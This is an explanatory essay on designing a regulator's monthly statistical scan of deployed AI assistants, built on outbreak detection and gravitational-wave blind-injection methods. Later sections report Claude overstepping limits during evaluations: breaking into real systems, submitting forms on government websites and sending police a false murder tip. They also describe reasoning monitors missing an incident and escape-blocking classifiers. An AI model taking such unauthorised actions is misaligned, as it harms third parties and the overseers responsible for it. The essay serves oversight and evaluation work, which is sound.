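Since the early 1990s, the public health agency for England and Wales has also scanned laboratory reports every week for outbreaks of infectious disease. For each organism, a program fits a curve to past weekly counts and flags any week whose count is too far above the curve. A scan of 2,000 organisms with a threshold of 0.5% would raise about ten false alarms a week.

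Noufaily, Enki and colleagues (2013), in *An improved algorithm for outbreak detection in multiple surveillance systems*, changed how the program handled trends, seasons and past outbreaks to reduce the false alarms. They ran the old and new versions side by side on real data, and the new version raised far fewer alarms and was sometimes more sensitive. Past outbreaks left in the baseline make a new one look normal, so a better model of the background can reduce alarms and increase sensitivity at the same time, which a stricter threshold cannot do.

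Real records don't reliably label which weeks contained an outbreak, so researchers can't directly count the outbreaks an algorithm misses. To get around this, Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, separated 20 years of counts for more than 2,000 diseases into a background and a series of outbreaks. They then shifted one of the two by a year and recombined them to create realistic data with outbreaks in known places. On these data, two new algorithms performed about equally well, and both did better than the original.

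### Public data on deployed AI

The health agencies had a steady supply of counts with common definitions, but the AI regulator would have to set up its own because little of the data it needs is public.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, all of which include incident reporting. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. These reports will cover rare, extreme events and won't include the number of conversations in which each could have happened, so they won't show whether complaints about the insurer's assistant went up in May. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight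 in November, and California could use that process to ask for routine counts.

Developers publish more, but on a different timetable. Anthropic issues a system card with each new model and a risk report every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and now plans more frequent reports on model behaviour. Its usage studies describe the tasks people give Claude, not what happened to a particular company's customers.

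The most detailed monitoring figures concern Anthropic's own internal use. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists the share of each kind of traffic that Anthropic's offline monitors check. The table applies the same shares to the insurer's 10,000 monthly conversations and shows how many standard errors a rise in complaints from 2% to 2.3% would be.

| Anthropic's internal traffic | Share checked | Insurer's conversations at that share | Size of the rise |
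|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from common agent tools | All | 10,000 | 2.1 |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | 25% | 2,500 | 1.1 |
| Other reasoning that involves tool use | 5% | 500 | 0.5 |
| Other programmatic traffic with tool use | 0.2% | 20 | 0.1 |
| Everything else | 0.02% | 2 | 0.03 |

Low sampling rates may be enough to find behaviour that is common across heavy traffic, but they are useless for monitoring a single deployment. Anthropic's researchers receive about 50 cases a week for manual review after automatic filtering, so reviewers' time is also scarce.

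Some published rates are only upper limits. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists circumvention of restrictions at below 0.01% of outputs and clear dishonesty at below 0.0002%. If circumvention rose ninefold, from 0.001% to 0.009%, it would still be listed as below 0.01%.

Most of the counts exist, but different organizations hold them. The insurer knows how many customers complained and how many asked for a human agent. Its AI supplier knows when the model changed and how often the safety filters fired. The regulator would need both sets of records, along with common definitions, since one company's "complaint" may be another's "feedback". Outcomes that nobody records are harder to count, such as when a customer follows bad advice and never finds out. For those, staff would have to sample conversations and judge them.

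### A design for the monthly scan

Before the first month, the regulator publishes a list of every cell, how it calculates each expected count, and the groups of cells it will total. Any test outside the list, such as a split by language, goes into a log and counts only as a lead. A fixed list also exposes missing data, a problem Anthropic ran into in 2026 when it scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. The AI agent it used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set that included a fourth incident.

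Next, the regulator checks its p-values on the deployments where nothing changed. If many more of these control cells are flagged than chance allows, it has to correct the p-values before it contacts any company.

The scan covers totals as well as individual cells, because a fault in a supplier's model may raise many cells slightly. In disease surveillance, the method in *An Improved EWMA-Based Method for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Regions* similarly adds each region's cases to those of its neighbours, keeps a running total like the hospital regulator's, and controls the false discovery rate across regions. Its developers applied it successfully to a salmonella outbreak in 2011.

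The regulator then has to choose q, and its staff can check only 50 alarms a month. The table compares the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at q = 10% with checking the 50 largest results. All the real problems are four standard errors in size.

| Cells with a real problem | Benjamini–Hochberg: real | Benjamini–Hochberg: false | Top 50: real | Top 50: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 50 |
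| 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 7 or 8 | 42 or 43 |
| 50 | 24 | 3 | 33 | 17 |
| 100 | 57 | 6 | 48 | 2 |

In a month with 100 problems, q = 10% produces 63 alarms, more than the staff can handle, and a q of about 5% produces 50. In a quieter month, the same rule leaves staff idle while real problems fall just below the threshold. The regulator could therefore keep two lists. One contains the formal alarms at q = 5%, which justify contacting a company. The other uses the remaining staff capacity for the next largest results and includes an estimate of how many are flukes. In the month with ten problems, an estimated 85% or so of the top 50 results would be flukes. Checking the data in the office takes little time, so such a list may still be worth an afternoon of an analyst's time, but it would not justify writing to 50 companies.

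Finally, the regulator retests its alarms on the following month's data. With 50 cells to retest, the insurer's assistant needs about 243 complaints to be significant at 5% after a Bonferroni correction, compared with 269 when the correction covers the whole table. The retest would detect a lasting problem of four standard errors about 82% of the time.

### Planting problems in secret

None of these steps measures how many real problems the scan misses. Physicists searching for gravitational waves, the tiny ripples in space that colliding stars and black holes produce, have tackled this problem by adding a fake signal to their data.

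On 16 September 2010, a small team secretly moved the mirrors of the LIGO detectors in the United States and the Virgo detector in Italy to imitate a passing gravitational wave. The analysts knew that such tests might happen, but not when. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) describes how they found the signal and worked out its significance.

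A real gravitational wave reaches detectors thousands of kilometres apart at almost the same time, but most noise does not. To measure how often noise coincides by accident, the analysts shifted one detector's data by more than a wave's travel time and searched again. They found no match as strong as the candidate in 100 shifts, which showed only that such a fluke would happen less than once in 23 years. They then tried every possible five-second shift over four months of data, which gave the equivalent of 200,000 years of observation. This produced five accidental matches at least as strong as the candidate, or one every 40,000 years. Because they had searched three ranges of mass and two combinations of detectors, they applied a trial factor of six and reported a rate of one in 7,000 years.

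All five accidental matches paired the planted signal in one detector with noise in the other. When the analysts left out eight seconds around the event, no accidental match was as strong as the event. The signal had therefore inflated the background estimate it was compared against. Similarly, a bad update hidden among the regulator's control deployments would make other bad updates look normal.

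After the analysis was complete, the organisers revealed that the signal had been planted. The review *Gravitational Waves* (2012) reports that the exercise took an extreme amount of time and effort, and that some of the puzzles analysts ran into were caused by the slightly outdated software used to generate the signal. A single planted signal can test whether people and procedures work, but it can't measure a search's sensitivity. To measure sensitivity, Abadie and colleagues added large numbers of simulated signals to the recorded data and counted how many the search found.

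The regulator needs both kinds of test. Each month, software could add 20 artificial problems, each four standard errors in size, to randomly chosen cells. After a year, the measured share of these problems caught would be accurate to within about six percentage points, enough to tell whether it is near the 57% that theory predicts. The software should test each artificial problem separately in a copy of the table. If all 20 were added to the real table, about 11 would raise alarms, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would then allow roughly one more false alarm.

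One or two planted anomalies a month could be sent through to the investigators. These are most useful if they enter at the source, as complaints. Suppose test customers file 56 complaints about the insurer's assistant over a month. If the regulator's count rises by only 30, the company is probably losing complaints before they reach the table, and no statistical method applied to the table would reveal this.

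Such tests might have exposed a gap at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's filters did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so finding flagged conversations later required going back to the raw transcripts. Planting one forbidden question on each platform would probably have revealed the problem immediately. Testing a single part of the system is less informative. In April 2026, Anthropic amended its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) to clarify that its adversarial tests had covered only one key component of its monitoring.

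### Updates, shared models and single incidents

A supplier may update its model between the month that raised an alarm and the month that should confirm it. If complaints then fall, the original result may have been a fluke, the update may have fixed the problem, or the company may have acted because the regulator called. The hospital regulator faced the same ambiguity, since most alerts did not come back after it had contacted a trust and allowed time for improvements. An alarm that fades after an update should therefore be recorded as unresolved, not false. If the problem shows up in the text of conversations, the company can keep the transcripts from the alarm month, and staff can still test the old model by reading a fresh sample of them.

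Another difficulty is that many deployments run on the same few models. Pooling one supplier's 200 deployments seemed to turn a one-standard-error rise into a 14-sigma result, but that holds only if chance alone moves the supplier's average. If the averages normally drift by 0.3 standard errors from month to month, the same rise is only 3.2 sigma. With 20 suppliers and 50 measures there are 1,000 such averages, and chance would push at least one of them past 3.2 sigma in about half of all ordinary months. The regulator can estimate the drift from past months, though 20 suppliers give only 240 values a year for each measure.

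Some events also call for action the first time they happen. In October 2026, Anthropic described four kinds of unintended action that Claude had taken during evaluations and internal use, including running commands on a server through a basic software flaw and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, but it notified every agency and briefed the White House. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that, in one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a homicide tip that began, "I may have information regarding this case."

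A monthly scan would ignore a single false murder tip to the police. Suppose a cell counts false police reports, with 0.01 expected per month. One report has a p-value of about 0.01, and if all 100,000 cells were like this one, about 1,000 would record an event every month by chance. It would take at least two reports in the same cell to raise an alarm. But a false murder tip matters whatever the background rate, and someone can confirm that it happened by reading the transcript.

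The size of the search also matters when looking for such events. After discovering the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first filter flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. If Claude had wrongly reported one in 10,000 of the flagged transcripts, people would have had about 920 false reports to read.

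Misses are more worrying than false alarms. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, it found that they would have missed the worst of the four incidents, because the reasoning led them to treat the situation as a simulation. A count based on such monitors would stay low in the cases that matter, whatever threshold the regulator chose. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier Anthropic has built that works on single actions. It blocks an attempt to escape a test environment before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

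The regulator therefore needs a separate route for serious incidents, which a single case is enough to trigger. Statistics become useful again afterwards, for estimating how often the same thing happens. If staff read 1,000 more of a deployment's conversations and find no second case, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which for the insurer's assistant would be 30 conversations a month.
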